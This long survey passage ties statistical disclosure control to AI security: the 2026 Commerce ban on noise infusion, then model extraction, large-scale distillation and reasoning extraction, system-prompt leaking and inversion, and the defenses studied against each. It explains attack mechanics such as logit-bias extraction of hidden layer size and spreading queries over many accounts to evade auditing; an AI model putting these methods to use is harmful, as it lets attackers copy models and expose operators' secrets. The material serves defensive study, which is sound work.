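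In April 2026, Bockrath and Yorgason of the Bureau of Economic Analysis were still preparing to extend the use of noise. Their paper *Noise Infusion at BEA* (2026) sets out a plan to replace suppressed cells with noisy ones, starting that summer with statistics on foreign investment. On June 4 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, ordered in *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that "noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product." Its agencies must prefer coarsening, which means rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges, and may suppress figures only as a last resort.

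The department gave accuracy as its reason. Its spokesperson told reporters that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but gave no examples when asked. Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, expected coarsening to reduce detail drastically and thought most mapmakers would find the resulting redistricting data unusable. Desfontaines argued in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that banning noise does not remove the trade-off it was used to manage.

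Besides differential privacy, the ban covers record swapping and synthetic data, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 methods either. But Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that officials still permit random subsampling and probabilistic rounding, because these leave the underlying records intact. Both resemble methods that Denning and others studied decades ago. Both also add random error to published figures, and without a privacy budget nobody has a general rule for how many such figures are safe to release.

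The Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said in August that the confidentiality law still forbids publishing anything that would permit re-identification, including through reconstruction. The Bureau must therefore meet the same legal standard with fewer tools. Even coarse tables give an attacker exact equations if their counts are exact. The Bureau will therefore have to do a form of query auditing, on a far larger scale than the hospital's, to check how closely each new set of tables, combined with the earlier ones, narrows down the possible records.

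Accounts of how much data would be lost differ, even for the same public session on August 2. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reported that officials said they were not discontinuing any data products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, relying on attendees' notes, reported that entire data sets would disappear. Officials also pointed out that the last redistricting file without such noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no figures for the voting-age population, and block data for only some areas.

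The ban immediately delayed the 2025 estimates from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey. On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for them because it was still looking for methods that complied. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, protested a month later. The signatories included IPUMS, the data center that Ruggles founded, so opposition to the ban is not confined to supporters of the 2020 system.

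The dispute now extends to what the census should ask. Jarosz and colleagues describe leaked planning documents that use the order as grounds for dropping race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 form. In September the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed restrictions on demographic questions, arguing that characteristics such as race are immaterial to the count. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reported nearly 150,000 public comments by mid-November. Dropping the race question would keep the census from disclosing anyone's answer to it, but courts and states would lose the figures they use to apply the Voting Rights Act.

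The order does not affect data already published, and a later administration could revoke it before 2030. For now, the Bureau plans to release trial tables in mid-2027 with a simulated file of census records, so that outside researchers can compare the two and measure accuracy and protection.

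## Restricting and monitoring access to AI models, 2016 to 2026

Unlike the Census Bureau, which can test a set of tables for months before releasing them, a company that sells access to an AI model has to answer requests as they arrive. It also wants to protect the model itself. Over the past ten years, such companies have come to use all three families of defense from the database literature. They restrict what users can request, look for suspicious combinations of requests, and alter some of the answers.

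### Confidence scores as equations

In 2016 Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that customers could copy simple models through the interfaces of commercial prediction services. Such a service might take a loan applicant's details and return "will repay" with a confidence of 84.37 percent. In a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, the confidence p depends on the inputs x₁ to xₙ through

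ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b are secret. The customer knows the inputs and p, so each answer gives a linear equation in the secret numbers, just as each salary total did.

The obvious defense is to round or withhold the score. If the service rounds 84.37 percent to 84 percent, the customer knows only that the left-hand side is between about 1.62 and 1.70. If it returns "will repay" without a score, the customer learns only that the left-hand side is positive. Both measures slow copying, but Tramèr and colleagues found that harmful copying was still possible without the scores. The measures also hurt honest customers, such as a bank that needs the scores to identify doubtful applications for human review.

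### One layer of a production model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12 in query fees. This layer turns the model's internal state, a list of h numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI had never published h for either model, but it confirmed the researchers' values of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For two GPT-3.5 models, the researchers measured only h, and OpenAI asked them to keep it secret. No known method recovers a whole large language model through queries.

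The recovered layer matches the real one only up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover deeper layers and no immediate practical consequences. Still, they describe their attack as the first to extract precise information about a deployed transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

The leak exists because tens of thousands of token scores are computed from a few thousand internal numbers, so the scores follow patterns that reveal h. OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but a separate setting, logit bias, let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Access to both features made the attack about ten times cheaper.

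The table lists the main defenses that Carlini and colleagues considered, sorted into the database families where they fit.

| Defense | Family | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Restriction | Developers lose a way to control the wording or format of replies |
| Replace it with a list of banned tokens | Restriction | Developers can forbid tokens but not favor them |
| Forbid logit bias and log probabilities in one request | Restriction | Only people who need both together lose anything |
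| Limit logit-bias requests for each prompt | Auditing | The company must keep and pool everyone's request history |
| Add noise to the scores | Perturbation | The scores become less useful |
| Add fake dimensions to the final layer | Perturbation | Very little, if the additions are small |
| Redesign the final layer | Change to the model | The model becomes less efficient |

The limit on requests for each prompt raises two problems familiar from query auditing. The company must choose the limit without using the true value of h, because otherwise a user who discovered the limit could work out h. Simulatable auditing likewise requires that refusals not depend on the secret. The company must also count all users' requests together, since one person can open many accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling requests in this way could itself threaten users' privacy.

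The noise test added the same error each time a prompt was repeated, which is the old remedy against averaging. Larger errors made the recovered layer less accurate but also made the scores less useful. Storing a model's weights with less precision introduces small errors too, but these did not help. The attack recovered the same h from Llama-7B, an open model, after the same number of queries whether the weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits.

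Withholding log probabilities slows the attack without ruling it out. A reply of one token from a vocabulary of l tokens carries at most log₂ l bits of information, which is about 17 bits if l is 100,000. Learning 100,000 scores to 25 bits each therefore takes at least

100,000 × 25 / log₂ 100,000 ≈ 150,000

replies. This calculation assumes that the scores are independent and evenly spread, which real scores are not. If users can adjust only 300 tokens at a time, as in OpenAI's interface, the minimum roughly doubles. The best method that Carlini and colleagues found came within a factor of two of that limit. As with Dobkin's bound for overlapping sums, the limit makes an attack more expensive, and the company still has to decide whether it is expensive enough. Ten times the price of ada's final layer would have been only $40.

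OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues privately told them about the attack. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped users from combining log probabilities with a setting that repeated the prompt. Some newer models don't provide log probabilities, which also makes their hidden prompts harder to recover.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without learning any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a form of extraction when a company uses a rival's model without permission.

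A database attacker has to deduce the secret from answers that do not state it, whereas someone distilling an AI model only has to collect the answers and train on them. This makes it hard to withhold what a distiller wants while giving customers what they pay for. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a researcher and a distiller may both ask for the same mathematical proof, and that leaving out steps would harm both.

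In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its model Claude. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

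The US government has made similar accusations. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites an April White House memorandum about industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and describes a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations." According to the agencies, the companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

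Outsiders can do little to check accusations about who was responsible, and the companies making them compete with the ones they accuse. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI linked a later campaign partly to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence. Javaheri and colleagues recall that earlier allegations against DeepSeek drew rebuttals before they resurfaced.

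For the comparison with databases, the method matters more than who used it. Adam and Wortmann worried that a few users might share their answers, but Anthropic and the agencies describe a market that supplies thousands of accounts. A company that serves a valuable model therefore has to treat collusion as normal.

### Restricting access to the reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning makes especially good training data because it contains the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) notes that companies therefore often omit the reasoning or show only a summary. Statistical agencies similarly suppress the most sensitive cells in a table.

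*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic measured how much summarizing a model's reasoning hinders copying. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8 percent.

Users have also extracted reasoning that companies withhold. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who had been extracting protected reasoning since early July. They manipulated their interactions with the models to get the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its stored conversations. As with the salary totals, the leak went through the ordinary interface.

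Anthropic first responds to such attempts with restrictions. 许 reports that API accounts opened after August 31, 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organization that made a request can access Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning for that request. Some developers had to update their software as a result.

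A two-stage classifier also looks for attempts to extract reasoning. For example, it has caught requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent. If the errors were spread evenly, a developer whose program sends 5,000 requests a day could lose up to five of them. Since September 24, Anthropic has again charged for requests blocked by a safeguard if that safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent. This makes repeated probing expensive, but honest users also pay for requests that are blocked by mistake.

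Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that the company's new methods reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, specifies that the reduction was measured in reasoning tokens.

This is the best evidence so far that a provider can greatly reduce copying while still serving customers. But Anthropic calls it early evidence, and presumably the company can count only the extraction it detects. The evidence also measures how much data the copiers got, not how good their models became. A 90 percent cut to a campaign of 13 million exchanges would still leave 1.3 million.

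### Auditing across accounts

A single distillation request usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many customers might send something like it. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow ability, arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

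To detect this, the company has to combine the histories of separate accounts, as the shared log did for databases. DeepSeek's accounts had synchronized traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest other signs, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more traffic than expected for their price. Anthropic has built tools to find coordinated accounts and tightened identity checks in its programs for students, security researchers and startups, because fraudsters most often used those programs to get accounts.

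These methods lack one strength of Audit Expert, which could prove whether a set of totals determined a salary. No such calculation can show whether a set of replies is enough to copy a model's programming ability, and no particular reply completes the copy. An AI company therefore has to judge from the pattern of requests whether someone is distilling its model. McLeish's 1983 proposal to look for suspicious query patterns is closer to this approach, but attackers could evade that too. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers can often defeat methods for detecting malicious queries.

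Still, these defenses seem to depend heavily on account checks. The restriction on editing conversations applies to new accounts, and the stricter usage limits apply to accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Both would be easy to avoid if anyone could open unlimited accounts unnoticed. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away this traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens.

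The shared log's main drawback is that everyone has to share a single allowance. An AI company can avoid this by pooling only the accounts that seem to belong together and leaving everyone else with a separate allowance, but the protection then depends on grouping the accounts correctly.

A company also cannot see from its own logs what a distiller collects elsewhere. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records, and Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities. Anthropic argues that without such sharing, distillers can move to a model with weaker protection. Sharing also reduces honest customers' privacy, because more organizations learn how they use these services.

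### Noise that spoils copying

Perturbation would make the teacher's answers worse as training data while keeping them good enough for customers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes to do this by changing how the teacher picks each token. The company uses a stand-in for the unknown student and estimates how much each candidate token would harm it in training. If Δᵢ is the estimate for token i, zᵢ is the token's usual score and T is the temperature, the teacher picks the token with a probability proportional to

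exp(zᵢ/T + λΔᵢ).

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), the setting λ controls the trade-off between usefulness and protection. At λ = 0 the teacher behaves normally. The three candidate tokens in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. If the extra term adds 1 to the third token's score and nothing to the others, the probabilities become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The teacher then picks the third token more than twice as often, and it makes such choices throughout a long chain of reasoning.

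Javaheri and colleagues tested the method on small models at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. They think even 10 percent would probably be too much for a commercial service. The two milder strengths also lost nearly all their effect once the copier trained the student further.

Measuring only the teacher's accuracy can also hide harm to users. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produces reasoning that is ungrammatical, contains nonsense or gets stuck repeating the same tokens. With another method, Defensive Output Generation, the reasoning changes subject abruptly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found reasoning that switched to another language after a question in English. It calls such cases "anti-distillation hacking," because the final answer is still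 correct and a test that checks only answers misses the damage. A customer who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer would notice the damage immediately.

Later methods therefore try to keep the reasoning readable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation* rewrites the reasoning after the model has produced it, for instance by removing passages of self-talk, which carry little content but are hard for a student model to predict. The paper uses similarity measures and human judges to check that the information survived. *Hiding in Plain Sight* takes account of the few sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning, so that the changes are harder to detect.

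Noise worked better in large databases because an error that hid one person's salary barely affected the total that researchers wanted. An AI model's customers want the same text as a distiller, who uses it to train another model, so an error large enough to spoil the text for the distiller will often spoil it for customers too.

To avoid this problem, the NSA, CISA and FBI suggest subtly altering answers only for users suspected of distillation. Most customers would then get normal answers, but the method would be only as accurate as the auditing that identifies suspects. The agencies report that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer under suspicion may have no such checks and could unknowingly rely on an answer that the company had made worse.

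## Protecting system prompts, 2022 to 2026

Most hidden system prompts are easy to extract. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications, 200 on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and services from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. They sent each application a collection of known extraction requests and repeated every request ten times. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89 percent) revealed their prompts, and the rate was at least 81 percent on every platform. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro had already studied attacks of this kind in 2022.

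Yang and colleagues had no copies of the true prompts, so they asked developers for confirmation where they could. Otherwise they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies agreed in content and two researchers separately confirmed it. A model could invent the same false prompt seven times, but such inventions probably make up only a small part of the leaks they counted.

About 52 percent of the applications that leaked their prompts had instructions in them not to reveal the prompt, so those instructions failed in about 550 applications. The leaks don't show how often such instructions work, because nobody could read the prompts that stayed hidden.

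Every leaked prompt exposed its application's rules, which a competitor could use to copy the application. About 5 percent of the prompts also included material from private documents, 3 percent included personal details such as the developer's phone number or home address, and 1.6 percent included credentials. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to a mapping service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service on the developer's account. All six platforms acknowledged the findings, and Alibaba and Baidu classed them as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

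### Seven defenses compared

Yang and colleagues also tested seven defenses on three open models, using 50 prompts, 200 attacks per model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. Four add protective wording to the prompt. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) checks each reply before the user sees it. The last two, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, replace the text of the prompt with numbers.

A language model graded the results from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B. Lower scores are better for leakage, and higher scores for the other two measures. Consistency is how closely replies to ordinary questions match those of the undefended application.

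| Defense | Approach | Leakage | Answer quality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Insertion | Added wording | 6.0 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Repeated Prefix | Added wording | 5.6 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Fake Prompt | Added wording | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Only Local Lookup | Added wording | 7.1 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| PromptKeeper | Check on each reply | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| PromptObfuscation | Numbers instead of text | 1.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
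| SysVec | Numbers instead of text | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

None of the seven methods both protects the prompt well and preserves answer quality. The added wording hardly affects ordinary answers but leaves much of the prompt exposed. The two methods that remove the text stop nearly all direct extraction but make the application noticeably worse. PromptKeeper protected the other two models much better, with leakage scores of about 2.5, but their answer quality was only 4.0 and 4.5.

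PromptObfuscation replaces the text of the system prompt with a soft prompt. A model normally converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. In a soft prompt, the operator supplies these lists directly and tunes them until the model behaves as it did with the original text. SysVec does something similar deeper inside the model. Because the model never receives the original words, it can't simply repeat them. But the operator tunes the numbers on a limited set of questions and answers, so the model can lose rules that appear in a long prompt but aren't involved in any of those examples.

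Yang and colleagues designed an eighth defense, AREA, to avoid this loss. It keeps the original text, adds an instruction not to reveal it, and puts a short soft prompt after that instruction. They based the design on their study of attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. In successful attacks, the attacker's text had most of the attention when the model chose the first word of its reply, and the protective instruction had very little. Models calculate these weights by exponentiating scores, so a token whose score is higher by 1 gets 2.7 times the weight. AREA tunes the soft prompt to shift attention back to the instruction while changing ordinary answers as little as possible.

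On Llama 3.1 8B, AREA had a leakage score of 1.4, an answer quality of 7.1 and a consistency of 6.9. Tuning it took about nine minutes per prompt, compared with 30 to 39 minutes for SysVec and PromptObfuscation. AREA had the best balance in the comparison, though Yang and colleagues were testing their own method. They also tried a stronger attack, comparing each attempt with the true prompt and keeping the most successful ones. After 90 rounds, AREA revealed much of the prompt's meaning, mostly in paraphrase. A real attacker has no true prompt to compare with, so this test shows roughly the worst case.

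In all these tests, the attacker asked for the prompt in some way, so a low leakage score doesn't show that a defense stops ordinary replies from revealing information about the prompt.

### What ordinary answers reveal

The system prompt affects the probability of every token in every reply. Suppose a competitor has narrowed the furniture shop's prompt down to two possibilities. Under the first, 60 percent of replies to a certain question mention free delivery, and under the second, 50 percent do. One reply reveals little. If it mentions free delivery, it multiplies the odds in favor of the first prompt by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and if it doesn't, it multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

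With 270 replies, the competitor can expect about 162 mentions under the first prompt and 135 under the second, with a standard deviation of about 8 in both cases. If the competitor guesses the first prompt whenever there are more than 148 mentions, the guess will be wrong about 5 percent of the time, whichever prompt is in use. An interface that returns 128 replies per request would supply enough in three requests.

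When both percentages are near 50 and differ by a fraction d, the number of replies needed for this accuracy is about

2.7/d².

Halving the gap to 5 percentage points therefore quadruples the number, to about 1,080. The user can average away sampling randomness, just as they could average away fresh noise in a database.

Real attackers rarely start with two candidate prompts. Language model inversion instead trains a second model to guess the prompt from the first model's output. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the probabilities of the next token, which for Llama 2 are a list of 32,000 numbers. From one list per prompt, they recovered word for word 27 percent of the prompts given to the 7B model. An inverter trained on the text of one reply per prompt from the chat version recovered none exactly.

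To test why the probabilities reveal so much, they also replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the model's output before and after. The most likely next tokens soon became almost the same again, but small differences remained among the unlikely ones, even far from the replaced word. Unlikely tokens almost never appear in a reply, so a user who sees only text misses most of this information.

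Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text without probabilities and set the temperature to 0. A user would then learn nothing more by repeating a question. But each new question still produces a reply that depends on the system prompt, and later methods reconstruct prompts from the text of replies alone.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) obtained the strongest results for recovering prompts from token probabilities, in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. They used the probabilities for up to 64 successive tokens, since some parts of a prompt affect only later parts of the reply. For the chat version of Llama 2, they recovered 51 percent of prompts exactly, compared with 23 percent for the earlier probability-based method. On a set of programming prompts, they recovered 60 percent, compared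 with 17 percent for the best earlier method.

The main test set was mostly ordinary instructions, and system prompts were much harder to recover. A measure of word overlap reached 89 percent on that set but only 34 to 38 percent on two collections of system prompts. Nazir and colleagues also note that a company can block their attack by removing logit bias, and many newer models no longer return log probabilities anyway.

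An attacker who gets only text from a service can still learn most of its system prompt's meaning. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) reconstructed 500 system prompts, using one reply to each of eight questions per prompt. The reconstructions averaged 92.8 on a scale where 100 means identical in meaning, but only two matched the original word for word. The attacker also needs the model's weights, which is realistic for services built on models that anyone can download.

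*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) describes reconstructing prompts from a single reply, without access to the weights. It reports an exact-match score of about 65 percent, but for user prompts of roughly 25 to 30 tokens on a very small model. The score probably counts matching tokens rather than whole prompts, because word overlap averaged only 64 percent, and every prompt recovered exactly would have an overlap of 100 percent. The score fell to 17 percent for replies from a model of a different family. These results therefore provide little evidence about long system prompts on a large commercial model.

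Making a model's replies more random does not protect prompts much. When Ye and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.5 to 2, a setting at which replies are erratic, the score for matching phrases in user prompts fell only from 35 to 30. Adding noise inside the model worked better, but even a moderate amount lowered the quality of its answers by about 8 percent.

### Which assumptions of the reconstruction theorem hold

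These attacks resemble database reconstruction, but Dinur and Nissim's theorem does not apply to them directly. The table compares the theorem's conditions with those an attacker faces when trying to recover a system prompt.

| Condition | Does it hold for prompts? |
|---|---|
| The secret is one bit per record | No. A prompt is a text whose instructions affect each other. |
| The attacker can choose which records a query covers | Only partly. The attacker can ask anything, but can't make a reply depend on chosen sentences and no others. |
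| The attacker can calculate what any candidate would have answered | Partly. Replies aren't sums, but someone with the same model can see how it behaves with a candidate prompt. |
| The errors have a known limit | No, but the errors from sampling are independent, so they average out. |
| The data stay the same | Usually, until the operator edits the prompt or changes the model. |
| The attacker gets enough answers | Usually. |

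In the theorem, any database that fits all the answers must be close to the real one. Without the theorem's conditions, a prompt can fit every reply and still differ from the real one in most of its words, because many wordings produce the same behavior. This would explain why Ye and colleagues recovered the meaning so much more often than the text. No theorem guarantees that an attacker can recover the wording, but the operator still has no guarantee of secrecy.

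### PromptKeeper and the problem of refusals

PromptKeeper checks whether a reply depends too much on the prompt. Before the application opens, the operator generates one sample of replies with the prompt and another without it. For each reply, the software calculates the average log probability of its tokens, given the prompt s and the question u:

M = (1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | s, u, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

M is −0.13 for a three-token reply with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and −0.94 for one with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. A reply that repeats the prompt will usually be easy to predict for a model that has the prompt in its context, so M will be close to zero.

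The two samples show how common each value of M is with and without the prompt. When a user asks a question, PromptKeeper generates the normal reply, calculates its M and divides that value's frequency with the prompt by its frequency without it. A high ratio suggests a leak. The operator sets a tolerance, the share of leaking replies that the test may let through. Jiang and colleagues used 5 percent. A higher tolerance keeps more of the prompt's normal effect but protects the prompt less.

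A defense must also decide what to send when its test finds a leak. Jiang and colleagues show that refusals leak information too. In their demonstration, the prompt limited emails to 100 words. The test let the model state limits far from 100 but blocked statements close to it, so the pattern of refusals revealed the limit. Database auditors that checked the true answer had the same problem.

PromptKeeper therefore replaces the system prompt with a dummy of similar length that contains only generic instructions, has the model answer the question again, and sends that answer instead. In the demonstration, the model then stated whatever limit the user suggested, including limits near 100, and the pattern disappeared.

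Simulatable auditing solves the problem by ignoring the true answer when deciding whether to respond. PromptKeeper uses both the prompt and the true reply to decide, then tries to hide its decision, which works only if users can't recognize the substitute reply. They might notice, for example, if a furniture assistant suddenly stopped recommending the shop's own brand. A strictly simulatable auditor would be of little use here, however, because it would have to refuse any question whose reply might reveal something under some possible prompt, and that includes nearly every useful question.

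Jiang and colleagues measured how closely an attacker's reconstruction matched the prompt in meaning. Their scores need a baseline, because even a guess made without access to the prompt scores well.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Extraction requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| Model never receives the prompt | 73.2 | 83.0 |

PromptKeeper worked as well against extraction requests as leaving out the system prompt. It removed about three quarters of the attacker's advantage when the attacker asked ordinary questions, and about 60 percent on a Mistral model.

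This is hard to reconcile with the leakage score of 5.9 that Yang and colleagues found for the same Llama model. The two studies used different prompts, attacks and measures, and the result may also depend heavily on how the operator calibrates the test. Yang and colleagues think PromptKeeper wrongly flags many ordinary replies because the log probabilities of those replies vary more than it assumes. A good reply should depend on the system prompt, so any test for that dependence will tend to flag good replies as leaks.

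The method also requires token probabilities, which an operator who rents a closed model may not get. Prompts that change with each question would need new samples every time. Jiang and colleagues tested the method only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Auditing the questions instead

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AdvGuard, a query auditor for prompts. It examines the questions in a session without access to the system prompt or the replies.

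A classifier first scores each question and blocks obvious extraction attempts. AdvGuard then links each remaining question to the most similar earlier one in the session if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Questions on different subjects mostly stay separate, while repeated attempts to get the same information form a growing cluster. The cluster's score is the sum of the similarities of its links. Thirty questions joined by 29 links of 0.8 each would score 23.2.

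AdvGuard uses a statistical test to pick out clusters with unusually high scores. But someone who asks for 30 revisions of the same essay also produces a large cluster, so a small neural network examines the pattern of links before AdvGuard blocks anything. If the network classifies the cluster as an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further questions in that session.

In tests with one attack query for every nine ordinary ones, AdvGuard caught between 91 and 100 percent of the attack queries. It wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of the ordinary ones, and less than 1 percent in most tests. Attacks probably make up a much smaller share of queries to real services. If 100 of 100,000 queries were attacks, a false-alarm rate of 3.4 percent would flag about 3,400 ordinary queries, and even 0.5 percent would flag about 500.

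Nayan and colleagues also ran two attacks that adapt to the replies they get. The attacks recovered between 73 and 95 percent of prompts exactly without a defense, and at most 1 percent with AdvGuard. PromptKeeper did about equally well in the same test, but it needs the prompt and the probabilities.

AdvGuard doesn't use the system prompt, so its refusals can't reveal anything about the prompt. It resembles Audit Expert in this respect, but it only detects questions that look like extraction attempts, and Nayan and colleagues do not claim that the replies it allows are safe.

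The cluster analysis begins only when at least 30 questions are linked, but Ye and colleagues recovered most of the meaning of system prompts from replies to eight questions. Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard against extraction attacks but not against inversion from ordinary questions, which it would probably let through.

AdvGuard keeps a separate history for each session, and Nayan and colleagues say that it also doesn't cover collusion, in which an attack uses several accounts or sessions. They argue that spreading an attack out makes it less efficient. That may be true when each question builds on the last reply, but not when the attacker is counting how often a trait appears. The competitor who needs 270 replies can collect ten from each of 27 accounts without asking extra questions. A shared history for all users would expose more of these attacks, but thousands of honest customers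 also ask a furniture shop nearly the same questions.

### Why an effective prompt cannot be fully hidden

Differential privacy could in principle cover collusion and every method of inference. For a system prompt, the guarantee would have to hold for any two prompts s and s′ and any set S of replies:

Pr[reply ∈ S | s] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[reply ∈ S | s′].

The prompt is the whole database here, so the definition compares two entirely different prompts, one of which could be blank, instead of two databases that differ in one record. Suppose the model recommends the shop's own brand in 10 percent of replies with a blank prompt. With ε = 0.1, a prompt could raise this to at most about 11 percent. With ε = 1, the limit would be about 27 percent.

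Those limits apply to a single reply. If all customers share a total budget of 1, divided equally over 1,000 replies, each reply gets ε = 0.001. The shop's prompt could then raise its recommendations from 10 percent to at most 10.01 percent. Jiang and colleagues likewise note that a prompt is perfectly private only if the model never receives it.

Weaker protection has the same problem. If an operator reduced the prompt's effect to one percentage point, the competitor would need 27,000 replies to detect it, by the formula for the number of replies, but the prompt would change only about one reply in a hundred. If the shop wants its brand in 90 percent of replies instead of 10, a handful of replies will reveal the prompt's effect.

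An operator can much better protect information that doesn't have to affect replies, such as the prompt's exact wording. Another example is each individual complaint in a prompt that includes 500 customer complaints as background. Such a prompt resembles a database, because the assistant can use the common complaints without depending much on any one customer's.

Credentials should not be in the prompt. The travel planner's model had to request a route, but the software that sent the request to the mapping service could have held the key, and then no extraction attack could have gotten it from the model. Enforcing rules in software also limits the harm when users discover them. If the furniture shop's checkout rejects discounts above 15 percent, a customer who learns the limit still can't exceed it.

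Restriction is therefore the most useful of the three database approaches for prompts, provided that operators limit what they put in the prompt and don't just tell the model not to reveal it. Withholding log probabilities also helps, because it blocks the most accurate inversion methods. Auditing is worthwhile where the wording has commercial value, since AdvGuard and PromptKeeper can both stop many attempts to copy it. But auditing can't prevent customers from learning how the application behaves. Perturbation is the weakest of the three, because users can average out random variation, and stronger noise makes the answers worse. Soft prompts are a better way to protect the wording if the operator controls the model and checks that all the rules still work. Even with these defenses, operators should write prompts assuming that a competitor will eventually know what they contain.

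## Protecting unlearned content, 2019 to 2026

Deleting something a model learned in training is much harder than deleting a sentence from its system prompt, because no separate part of the weights holds one document. Interest in the problem grew with the European Union's "right to be forgotten", which lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. A hospital that deletes a patient's row from its database has no corresponding row to delete from a model trained on that database.

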